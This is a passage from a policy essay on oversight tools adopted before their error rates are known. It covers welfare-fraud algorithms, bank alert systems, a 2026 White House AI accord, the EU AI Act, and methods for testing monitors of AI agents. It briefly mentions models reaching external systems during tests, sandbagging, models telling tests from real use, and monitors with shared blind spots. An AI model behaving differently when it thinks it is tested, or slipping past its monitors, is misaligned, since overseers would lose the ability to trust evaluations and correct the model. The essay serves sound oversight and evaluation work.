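Claimants bore most of the harm. More than a thousand filed for bankruptcy, and some lost homes or jobs. The agency billed Grant Bauserman $19,910 in December 2014 and took his tax refund in June 2015, then declared its finding void that September. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that he and others could seek damages from the state.

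The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, and a court gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The agency had wrongly accused roughly 40,000 people, but about 3,000 share the settlement, receiving an average of less than $7,000 each. It covers people who had to pay, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to be heard (Michigan Public, 2023). The agency had separately begun refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017. In the federal case, the agency's supervisors won because the remaining plaintiffs hadn't shown that the procedures broke clearly established law.

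The pressure behind MiDAS came from the state budget. The agency had no competitor, and nothing suggests that it was racing another state.

### California suspends 1.1 million claims

California's Employment Development Department paid $114 billion in unemployment benefits between March 2020 and mid-January 2021. By its own count, 9.7% of the payments were fraudulent and another 17% were under investigation, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State ups unemployment fraud estimate into tens of billions*. CalMatters (2022), summarising findings by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, reports that revelations about the fraud embarrassed the department and that it then overcorrected.

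At the end of 2020 the department stopped payments without warning on 1.1 million claims that it and an outside contractor had identified as potentially fraudulent. (News reports at the time gave a wider total of 1.4 million frozen claims.) More than 600,000 people with legitimate claims got their accounts reopened, but only after weeks without payments, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2022). At least 55% of the flags were therefore false alarms.

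The true share could be much higher, because not everyone who failed to respond was a fraudster. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* reports that by February 2021, about 409,000 people had verified their identities, 71,000 had given up or been unable to do so, and 454,000 had never opened the email asking them to. The department classed only 67,000 claims as known or suspected fraud. A criminal using a stolen name might ignore such an email, but so might someone who had found a job, and other legitimate claimants might have missed it because it went to spam. Precision could be as high as 45% or far lower, depending on how many of the people who didn't respond were fraudsters.

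The pressure was political, and each week of delay could have sent more money to criminals. That is a decent argument for acting before the tool's error rates were known, but a weaker one for suspending everyone at once. Had the department first checked a random 1,000 of the flagged claims, it could have estimated the share of legitimate ones to within about three percentage points, though people who didn't answer would have added some uncertainty. It could also have asked for proof of identity before cutting off the lower-risk claims. ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts* reports that the Legislative Analyst's Office was calling for a more "rational" approach within weeks. The false alarms hurt people who had lost their jobs and were waiting for money to live on.

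### A British pilot that didn't hold up

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions did test its tool for flagging suspicious housing benefit claims before using it widely. According to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), two out of three cases the tool marked as high risk in a pilot were receiving the wrong amount, and the department used that result to justify a national rollout. But over the next three years, about two thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, and more than 200,000 people were wrongly investigated, according to official figures in The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024).

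A lower base rate could explain a fall in precision from two thirds to one third even if the tool's miss rate and false alarm rate hadn't changed. For this to be the full explanation, the odds of a claim being wrong would have had to fall to a quarter of their level in the pilot. For instance, if 30% of the pilot's claims were wrong, only about 10% of the claims in national use would have been. The pilot may have covered unusual claims, or the tool may have become less accurate.

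A precision of one third isn't necessarily bad for a tool that only chooses whom to review, and nobody received a 400% penalty because of a flag alone. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that obtained the data, puts the cost of the pointless checks at £4.4 million, or roughly £22 per person wrongly flagged. That figure covers only the government's cost. Claimants also spent time finding documents and worried about losing help with their rent.

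Because staff reviewed the flagged claims, the department could have seen within months that precision had fallen. The public learned of it three years later, through a freedom of information request. The department was probably under budget pressure, since overpaying benefits is expensive. As in Michigan, the miss rate is still unknown.

### Banks that buy alerts to satisfy supervisors

Banks have to report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and supervisors can punish banks with weak controls. Most large banks therefore run transaction monitoring software. Its rules flag patterns such as repeated cash deposits just below a reporting limit, or money that leaves an account as soon as it arrives. An analyst reviews each alert and either closes it or files a report.

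A stolen card costs a bank money, but a money launderer may be a profitable customer, so banks buy anti-money-laundering software mainly to satisfy their supervisors. Supervisors can check whether a bank has a system and clears its alerts on time far more easily than they can check whether the system catches launderers.

Few alerts lead to a report, and investigators follow up few of the reports. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, 19 institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Some reports don't begin with an alert, so at most about 4% of the alerts led to a report. Among banks that kept count, police and prosecutors typically followed up about 4% of the reports. The institute lobbies for changes to these rules, but Europol, the EU's police agency, also found low follow-up in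 2017, with investigators taking up only about 10% of such reports.

These figures aren't precision rates, because investigators may ignore a good report when they're short of staff, or find it useful only years later. But the banks' incentives suggest that many reports have little value. The economist Előd Takáts showed in a 2011 model, "A Theory of 'Crying Wolf'", that heavy fines for failing to report can lead banks to report so much that investigators can't pick out the serious cases. As with platforms facing fines over unlawful posts, the penalties are one-sided, because a bank pays almost nothing for reporting an honest customer.

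Nobody knows what share of laundering the software misses, because that would require a count of all the laundering that passes through a bank. Convictions are too few to supply that count, and some began with the banks' own reports, so relying on them would make the software look better than it is. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze well under 1% of laundered criminal money. That estimate is rough and reflects the work of police and courts as well as software.

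A bank can also leave transactions out of its monitoring. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion, prosecutors said its automated system had not monitored 92% of its transaction volume over six years. They also said a policy of holding spending flat had kept the bank from improving its controls. Supervisory pressure made the bank run a system, but pressure on costs limited what the system covered. Monitoring errors harm victims of the crimes a bank misses, as well as honest customers whose payments it delays or whose accounts it closes because of false alarms.

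### Amsterdam tests a tool and drops it

In 2021 Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a system meant to detect welfare fraud without treating applicants unfairly. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project, and the Rainforest Journalism Fund has published an outline of their findings. Early tests showed that the model was biased, so the city revised it and then tried the new version on real applications.

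The City of Amsterdam says in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms that the pilot ran from April to July 2023. The model used 15 pieces of data to label each application as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the label. The city said it would decide after the pilot whether to adopt the method. Some bias remained in the pilot, including bias against women. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the system was neither fair nor effective enough, and the city abandoned it despite the time and money it had spent.

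Several features of the pilot made stopping easier. Employees were still handling applications, so the city could continue without the model, whereas Michigan had laid off its investigators. An applicant's silence didn't count as proof that the model was right. If employees checked both kinds of label with equal care, they could also find cases the model had missed, which none of the other agencies' reviews could do. The city was also looking for unfairness as well as fraud, so the model could fail even if it saved money.

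Amsterdam's politics probably helped too. False accusations had become politically damaging for Dutch politicians, whereas in Michigan they had brought in revenue. The Dutch government had resigned in January 2021 after the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and Undark notes that a Dutch court had ordered the government to stop using another welfare-fraud algorithm.

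The pilot's model learned from historical data, so if past investigators had looked harder at some groups than at others, its labels would have carried the same bias. An employee who sees the model's label before making a judgement may also be inclined to agree with it. The city released several versions of the model, along with data on how they had assessed real applicants, which allowed journalists to examine the results. Applicants bore the consequences of any mistakes the model made during those few months, but a person made a judgement before any decision about their benefits.

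## Why regulators accept tools without error rates

A regulator could end the two-firm dilemma by making every firm wait for test results, since a firm doesn't fall behind if its rivals have to wait too. But most rules on oversight tools only require firms to monitor something, and set no limit on how much the monitoring may miss.

### How having a tool comes to count as compliance

Rules that require monitoring often follow a scandal. Lawmakers want firms to watch for the problem, and they can require that in a sentence. A maximum miss rate is much harder to write into law, because somebody first has to decide which cases to test and how to establish the ground truth. Lawmakers therefore leave the number to a later technical standard, or ask for an "appropriate" level of performance. The duty to monitor may take effect before the standard is ready.

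An inspector who visits a firm before its tool's error rate is known has no figure to check and usually no labelled test cases. But the inspector can ask for the contract with the tool's seller, the firm's written monitoring policy and a record of who dealt with each alarm, and will pass the firm if these documents are in order.

Papers like these are process evidence, which shows that a firm has a tool and follows its own procedures. Process evidence could have revealed that TD Bank's system skipped 92% of its transaction volume, which no test of the system on monitored payments would have shown. But it can't show how often a tool is wrong about the cases it does check, which requires performance evidence.

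Regulators are tempted to review paperwork instead of measuring error rates because it takes much less staff time. Suppose a regulator supervises 50 firms and wants good evidence that each firm's monitor misses no more than 1% of bad cases. By the rule of three, each monitor has to catch about 300 bad cases without a miss, which means 15,000 cases in all. If each case takes an hour to build and check, that is about a year's work for eight people, and the firms may update their tools before then. Spending two days on each firm's paperwork would take one person about five months. Giving every firm the same 300 cases would take less time than building separate sets, but those cases would resemble some firms' work much more than others'.

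Regulators probably also accept these tools to avoid blame. A regulator that let a firm run with no monitor looks negligent after a disaster, but one that accepted a poor monitor can say that everybody used it. Managers protect themselves in the same way when they buy second-rate security products from famous companies.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Several of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached external systems during tests. Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding".

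Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment" and ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
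3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

Taken literally, the first layer allows no break-ins at all, and no monitor tested so far could guarantee that. The second and third layers depend on what "operating as intended" means, which the accord doesn't define. Suppose a company intends its monitor to read every agent's log and send alarms to a review team within an hour. An auditor could satisfy the accord by planting 100 simulated break-ins and counting the alarms. But an auditor could also satisfy it by checking only that the monitor reads the logs and sends its alarms on time, and so give a clean report to a monitor that misses half of all break-ins.

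The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The December list of companies includes SpaceX instead of xAI, which was on the September list; Elon Musk runs both. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the dates from a White House statement.

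| Date | What each company agreed to do by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a roadmap for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

The companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The early start could be innocent, since an auditor needs time to learn how a company's systems work before testing them. But an auditor that helps write the standards in January will later judge its own work. The standards are also internal, so a company could set a low one and meet it.

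Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The board committee could meet in January, review standards that are a few days old, and have no audit to read. None of the five commitments requires a company to measure a miss rate, though a good roadmap could include a plan to do so.

### Who may audit, and who would check the auditors

The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. If an auditor agrees to a scope that leaves out the major risks, customers may mistake its favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of auditors' work. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited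 AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but anyone can see from the accord's text that the definitions are missing.

An auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible audit market would protect the public and stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The auditor has an interest in the second benefit, but Akerlof's argument about used cars applies to audits too, because a developer has little reason to pay for thoroughness that customers can't see.

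Even a government that wanted to define a qualified auditor would find it hard. Two weeks before the accord, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* found that no standard existed for a rigorous AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Yet auditors who work beside a company's staff may become their friends and find it harder to criticise them. Models can also behave differently depending on who appears to be asking. Researchers at Transluce found that models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously, although the effects were small on average. If models also respond this way to auditors, an audit could make a system look safer than it is in ordinary use.

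The government can examine some new models itself. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for companies to give officials access to new models for 30 days before release (Atlantic Council, *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, 2026). Officials use that time to look for cybersecurity threats from the model, which is different from measuring how often the company's own monitor fails. Outsiders can't easily judge these reviews either. In September, policy advocates had to ask Trump to publish the framework behind them (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

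Governments would need many more people to do more testing themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing regimes in other industries. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical audits that require inside access to a model, and leave more routine audits to private firms under public supervision. They estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU could need hundreds of staff.

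### Arguments over self-policing

Trump defended the accord partly by arguing that AI models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. The models are complex, but that makes inspection just as hard for the external auditors whom the companies have promised to hire. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang denied any conflict between innovation and safety (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Amodei also called it only a start, but David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and credited Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

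Critics mainly object that nobody can enforce the accord. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Vellante (2026), in *The AI control gap*, notes that no public authority has a right of access or can impose a penalty. He quotes Matt Calkins, who runs the business software company Appian and compares AI companies to banks and power stations. Governments make banks hold enough capital and power stations adopt safety procedures, instead of waiting to sue them after a disaster. The comparison supports binding duties, but AI regulators don't yet have an agreed way to calculate a monitor's miss rate, as bank supervisors do for a capital ratio.

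Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the race that drives unsafe decisions. Liability or a binding test requirement could make both firms in the two-firm game wait. The accord imposes neither, although a bad audit could hurt a company's reputation if it became public.

The best argument for this approach is that it is fast. If the companies keep to their schedule, they will have gone from signing a document to hiring auditors in about three months. The European Union started earlier and wrote far more detailed rules, but companies don't yet have to follow the most relevant ones.

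### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act became law in 2024. Its main oversight and accuracy requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants, monitors students for cheating in exams, or helps authorities decide whether to grant or reclaim public benefits. A system like Michigan's MiDAS would probably count as high-risk. The category excludes software for detecting financial fraud, and it would not usually include a monitor that reads a coding agent's logs.

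Sellers of high-risk systems have three relevant duties:

- **Human oversight.** They must design the system so that the people in charge can understand its limits, override it or stop it, and remain aware of the temptation to trust it too much.
- **Accuracy.** They must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and state its accuracy in the instructions.
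- **Monitoring after sale.** They must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life.

This clearly improves on the accord, because a buyer should receive a figure and the seller has to keep checking it. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy, and a seller could report an overall figure without separating misses from false alarms. For most uses on the high-risk list, the seller also assesses its own compliance without an outside body.

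The human oversight duty mainly requires that people be able to intervene, which doesn't guarantee that they will. A permission request gives a programmer a chance to stop a dangerous command, yet testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. A seller could present a well-designed stop button as evidence of oversight without knowing how often anybody presses it in time.

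Technical standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into something a company can check. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft released for public comment, in October 2025, covered quality management, meaning a company's procedures for developing and checking its systems, rather than how well those systems perform.

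The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting them once standards and other support were ready, or on a final date if that came first. In 2026 EU lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

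There was a cautious case for delaying the rules until standards existed. Without standards, each company would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant, and national authorities would have had little except paperwork to judge those guesses against. When rules take effect too early, companies can comply in ways that hide missing error rates.

But companies keep selling and using these systems during the extra 16 months. The Act largely exempts systems that were already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly (public authorities have a separate deadline). The delay therefore lets more systems qualify for the exemption and gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027. Fixed dates at least stop slow standards work from postponing the law indefinitely, but the duties could still take effect before the standards are ready.

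### Enforcement after the sale

The Federal Trade Commission has dealt more directly with false claims about error rates than any other US regulator. It acts against deceptive claims but usually has no power to approve a product before sale.

Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but it scored 53% in independent testing. Besides restricting the company's advertising, the FTC's order requires it to keep the evidence behind its claims, email customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more. The order doesn't set a minimum accuracy, so Workado could lawfully sell a detector that is right 53% of the time, provided it didn't claim more.

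Evolv sells scanners that use AI to look for weapons as people walk through. The FTC brought a case against Evolv in November 2024, when the scanners were in more than 800 schools. It alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well the scanners detected weapons and how well they ignored harmless belongings such as laptops. In October 2022, a student had carried a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner and stabbed another student. School staff then made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, according to the FTC.

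Evidence of performance existed, but buyers may not have seen it. The BBC reported in 2022 that the tool missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs in a private test, and that the public version of the results left this out. With so few attempts, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 61%, but even 24% would matter to a school.

Evolv's settlement with the FTC bars it from misrepresenting how well its scanners detect weapons, how often they raise false alarms, or how they compare with metal detectors. Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The company said the case was about its past marketing, not how well its technology works. That is partly fair, because the FTC never set a standard the scanners had to meet.

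The FTC brings such cases after adoption because it needs a claim that the seller has made to customers and evidence that the claim is false or unsupported. That evidence often comes from customers who have been using the product. Two years passed between the stabbing and the Evolv case. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, although breaking an order can lead to penalties.

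These orders may still make other sellers more careful about their numbers, but some may simply publish fewer of them, since a promise of "advanced protection" is much harder for the FTC to disprove than a promise of 98%. If an AI company told customers that it had met its commitments under the accord when it hadn't, the FTC could in principle treat that as deception. Duball observes, however, that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

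### The case for accepting tools early

A regulator that refused every tool without known error rates could make people less safe if companies ran their AI agents unmonitored while the tools were being tested. Suppose a monitor takes a year to validate, and an agent running during that year would take 1,000 bad actions, 400 of which the monitor would have caught. If the company runs the agent anyway, those 400 go uncaught because of the testing requirement. But if the company would keep the agent switched off until it had an approved monitor, the requirement prevents all 1,000.

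A rule could let firms run an untested monitor as an extra check but forbid them to cite it as a reason to launch a riskier system or remove human review. Under such a rule, the programmers who had switched off Claude Code's permission requests would keep whatever protection an untested classifier offered. Michigan would have had to keep its fraud investigators until it had tested MiDAS.

Testing also favours large firms. A $500,000 validation would take 10% of the revenue of a start-up earning $5 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a company earning $5 billion. If start-ups leave the market, buyers have fewer tools to choose from and the remaining firms have less reason to improve. Desai, whose firm would be paid for such work, concedes that a process too expensive for small developers would leave gaps. A regulator could partly answer this objection by paying for a shared test set,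 or by asking for stronger evidence only where a miss could do serious harm.

The hardest objection to answer is that a standard can lock in a method that is still improving. Anthropic changed auto mode's classifier repeatedly within months of its launch. If every change had needed a new approval, users would have waited longer for fixes to known weaknesses. Congress similarly locked in an existing method when it required agencies to use the signature-based EINSTEIN. A rule that specifies what a tool must achieve and leaves the method to the seller is less likely to have this effect, but tests also become outdated, and developers learn to pass them.

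These are good reasons to accept some tools before their error rates are known, but they do less to justify leaving the rates unknown afterwards. A regulator can accept a tool for a year on condition that the firm measures the tool's errors in use. Or it can at least require the firm to publish what it has measured, as the Digital Services Act does for content moderation. Either approach gives the regulator something to review on a fixed date.

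## How to measure a tool before relying on it

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to update appointments and bills without a person approving each change, and plans to rely on a monitor to block the dangerous ones. It can test the monitor first, in seven steps:

1. State the decision that depends on the monitor.
2. Define a bad case.
3. Collect or plant cases, both bad and harmless, whose correct answers the tester knows.
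4. Hide those cases from the monitor's developer.
5. Fix the alarm threshold, and the error rates that would be acceptable, before seeing any results.
6. Measure the miss rate and the false alarm rate, with confidence intervals.
7. Run the monitor silently beside the existing process, so that it records what it would have blocked while people keep making the decisions.

A hospital that sees the results before setting a threshold and defining "dangerous" can usually find a threshold or definition that makes the monitor look good enough.

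### The decision and the bad case

If the hospital adds the monitor as an extra check on top of human approval, it mainly needs to know whether staff can cope with the false alarms. If the monitor replaces human approval, the hospital needs to know the miss rates of both the monitor and the staff who approve changes now. Otherwise it can't tell whether the switch would make patients safer.

"A dangerous change" is too vague to label. "A change to a patient's record that no member of staff asked for" is better, although people will still disagree about unclear requests. To test the definition, two people can label the same 100 cases separately. If they disagree about 15 of them, the hospital should tighten the definition before it measures the tool's error rate.

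Makers of medical tests face the same problems. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews many of these tests before they go on sale, and its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends a precise definition of the disease and a reference standard, meaning the best available way to find out who has it. The guidance also warns against studying only very healthy and very ill people, because leaving out the hard cases makes a test look too accurate. The hospital would make this mistake if all its bad cases were mass deletions. It also needs harder cases, such as an agent cancelling the appointment of a different patient with the same name.

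To reduce the expense of labelling, a tester may run a second AI model on the same cases and have people check only those on which the two tools disagree. This can understate the monitor's miss rate, because nobody checks the bad cases that both tools miss. Suppose that, of 100 bad cases, both tools catch 75, the monitor alone catches 5, the second model alone catches 5, and both miss 15. People who check the ten disagreements will conclude that the monitor missed 5 of 85 bad cases, or 6%, when its true miss rate is 20%. The FDA rejects this method for medical tests. To get an unbiased figure, people must also check at least some of the cases on which the two tools agree.

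### Why random checks rarely reveal misses

When bad cases are rare, checking a random sample of what a monitor let through can leave its miss rate almost unknown. Suppose a monitor has caught 90 bad cases and left one million cases unflagged. Reviewers check 3,000 of the unflagged cases and find nothing bad. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged cases, or 1,000 cases, could still be bad. The monitor would then have caught only 90 of 1,090 bad cases, so the clean sample is consistent with any miss rate from zero to about 92%.

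At five minutes a case, those 3,000 checks take 250 hours and rule out very little. To show that the monitor missed no more than ten cases, a miss rate of 10% or less, reviewers would need to check about 260,000 unflagged cases without finding a bad one. That would take one person more than ten years. (The rule of three gives 300,000, but slightly fewer are enough when the sample is a large part of the whole.)

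Random checks are still worth doing. If 5,000 of the million unflagged cases were bad, a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly include some. Reviewers may also find a kind of bad case that nobody had thought to test for.

### Planted cases

When a tester plants bad cases, the number of unflagged cases no longer matters, because the tester knows how many bad ones went in.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports how often the software missed people known to be in a crowd. In 2022, 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) joined the crowds at five live police deployments of facial recognition in London, and each was asked to walk past the cameras ten times. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, later ran Corsight's software on the saved video with the volunteers' photographs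 on the watchlist. At a threshold that some live deployments have used, the software recognised the volunteers on 89% of their walks and missed them on 11%.

The catch rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. All five days were sunny, so the software might do worse on a wet winter evening. Many passers-by look down at their phones, but the organisers asked volunteers not to.

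Realism is an even bigger problem with AI agents. A tester can insert a bad action into a record of real work or instruct a model to misbehave, but both methods can produce cases that are too easy to detect, like many of METR's staged examples of sandbagging.

The hospital can check for this by mixing planted cases with real ones and asking experts to pick out the planted ones. If the experts can do this easily, the monitor may be responding to the same clues. The hospital can also compare the monitor's results on planted cases with its results on past incidents. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of the planted cases but only six of ten real ones. If its true catch rate on real incidents were also 95%, it would catch six or fewer out of ten only about once in 1,000 tries, so the planted cases are probably too easy. Several people should write the planted cases, because one person will tend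 to think of similar mistakes.

### How many cases to use

To estimate a miss rate *m* to within *d* either way, at 95% confidence, a tester needs about this many bad cases:

*n* = 1.96² × *m*(1 − *m*) ÷ *d*²

Estimating a miss rate of 10% to within five percentage points requires about 140 cases (3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025). The tester has to guess the miss rate beforehand. If it turned out to be 50%, the same margin would require about 385 cases.

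The exact formula behind the rule of three gives the number of bad cases a tool must catch, without missing any, to show that its miss rate is below a given limit.

| To show, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below | Bad cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A good tool can easily fail such a test. One that misses 0.5% of bad cases is well within a 1% limit, but it would catch all 299 only about 22% of the time. A tester who wants good tools to have a fair chance of passing needs more cases, and should decide beforehand how many misses to allow.

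These numbers are reliable only if the labels are correct, the test cases resemble real ones, and the cases are independent. The volunteers in London made about 4,000 walks. The 95% interval around the 11% miss rate would extend about one percentage point either way if every walk were independent, but closer to three points if each person's ten walks tended to have the same result.

The false alarm rate in that test is even less certain. The National Physical Laboratory estimates it at about 1 in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000 photographs, but it scaled that figure down from the result of a test with a watchlist ten times as large, in which the software wrongly matched only three of the volunteers.

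The FDA recommends reporting counts as well as percentages, which makes small tests easier to spot. In an example from its guidance, a test detects a disease in 44 of the 51 people who have it. The miss rate is about 14%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 26%. Anthropic's March test of auto mode was about the same size, with 52 real overeager actions.

### Hidden cases and a fixed threshold

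A developer who has seen the test cases can tune a tool to them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed its long-running tests of facial recognition to prevent this. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain the rules in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*. Developers send in finished software, and NIST runs it without supplying any images for training. If the software tries to contact a server, NIST stops all tests for that developer and deletes its reports. Developers can submit a new version only once every four months, partly to limit how fast they can tune it to the test.

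New developers were still joining NIST's face recognition tests in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Several large sellers, however, had left MITRE's security tests in 2025. One possible reason for the difference is that NIST runs the software itself, so taking part uses less of a seller's staff time.

A shared test can't cover every buyer's conditions. NIST's face tests leave out the effect of different cameras, so NIST (2021) recommended that airport officials also run tests with their own equipment. The hospital would likewise need to test the monitor on some cases from its own records, even if the monitor had done well in a national test.

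In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a similar service for AI models. NIST tests models on private data from outside organisations and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The first tests cover quantum dots, genomics and video. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* caution that performance on these tests shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data. None of the tests covers an oversight tool, but a group of hospitals could in principle supply labelled agent logs and share the cost of a hidden test.

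The threshold also has to stay fixed. With a watchlist of 18,000, Corsight's software raised too few false alarms at a threshold of 55 to show a difference between demographic groups. At 50, the difference was statistically significant, and at least one group had a false alarm rate above 1 in 1,000, so the laboratory no longer considered the software equitable. A seller who could choose the threshold after testing might advertise the catch rate from one and the false alarm rate from the other. In a January 2025 draft on AI medical devices, the FDA recommends that labels give the performance criteria the maker set in advance and the results at each threshold.

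Official guidance for AI is less developed. When NIST asked for comments on a draft about automated benchmarks, it said in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". A July document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, doesn't cover tests of safeguards or AI agents, although many of its practices also apply to agents.

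### The silent run

Planted cases are the best way to count misses, but a silent run is better for measuring false alarms because it uses the hospital's own work. To estimate a false alarm rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, the hospital needs about 9,500 harmless changes, which its agent might make in a few days. Staff would have to check only the 95 or so that the monitor flagged, which would take about eight hours.

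A silent monitor blocks nothing and alerts no one, so the hospital can't learn how the agent reacts to a block or how staff respond to alarms. If the monitor misses 10% of bad changes and staff wrongly dismiss 30% of correct alarms, 37% of bad changes get through. A short live trial, with planted cases and the usual human approval still in place, can measure the monitor and the staff together.

### Why a good result goes out of date

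A test result applies to the version tested. A reworded prompt can change both error rates, as it did for Kezendirane's small monitor, and a newer model may refuse to do the job. The hospital should therefore repeat its test whenever the monitor's model, prompt or threshold changes.

Repeating a full review for every update would delay fixes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) offers one way to avoid this for AI medical devices. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the maker submits a plan describing which changes it will make and how it will assess them. The seller of a monitor could agree to a similar plan and release each update once it passes the agreed tests.

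Agents also find new ways to misbehave, and a monitor that did well on familiar ones may not recognise them. In *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) conclude that many guardrails don't adapt readily to other models, types of attack or settings. The comparison with medicine is weakest here, because tumours don't change their behaviour in response to a new scanner.

Some models can detect when they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish records of tests from records of real use with an AUROC of 0.83. This matters most when the tester puts an agent in a simulated hospital and waits for it to misbehave, because the agent might behave well there and badly on real work. It matters less when the tester inserts a bad action into a finished record.

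A monitor may make the same mistakes as the model it watches, or as a second monitor. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two language models both answered a question wrong on one set of test questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two monitors each miss 20% of bad cases independently, only 4% get past both. If they miss the same cases, the second monitor catches nothing the first one missed, so a hospital that uses two monitors has to test them together.

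Human reviewers may also get worse as requests pile up, which appeared to happen to Anthropic's paid testers. Planting occasional test cases among real alarms shows whether reviewers are still paying attention. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

It is hard to know when a gradual decline in performance calls for action. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies, gathered at NIST workshops. Participants lacked good ground truth, wanted to know how to detect that a model had become stale, and saw a need for agreed limits on how far performance could fall.

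The hospital can set its own limit for when to investigate. Suppose its monitor normally misses 10% of bad cases and the hospital plants 25 of them a month as a test. If it investigates whenever the monitor misses six or more, it will raise a needless alarm in about 3% of months. If the miss rate rises to 30%, the hospital has about an 81% chance of noticing in the first month.

### What testing costs

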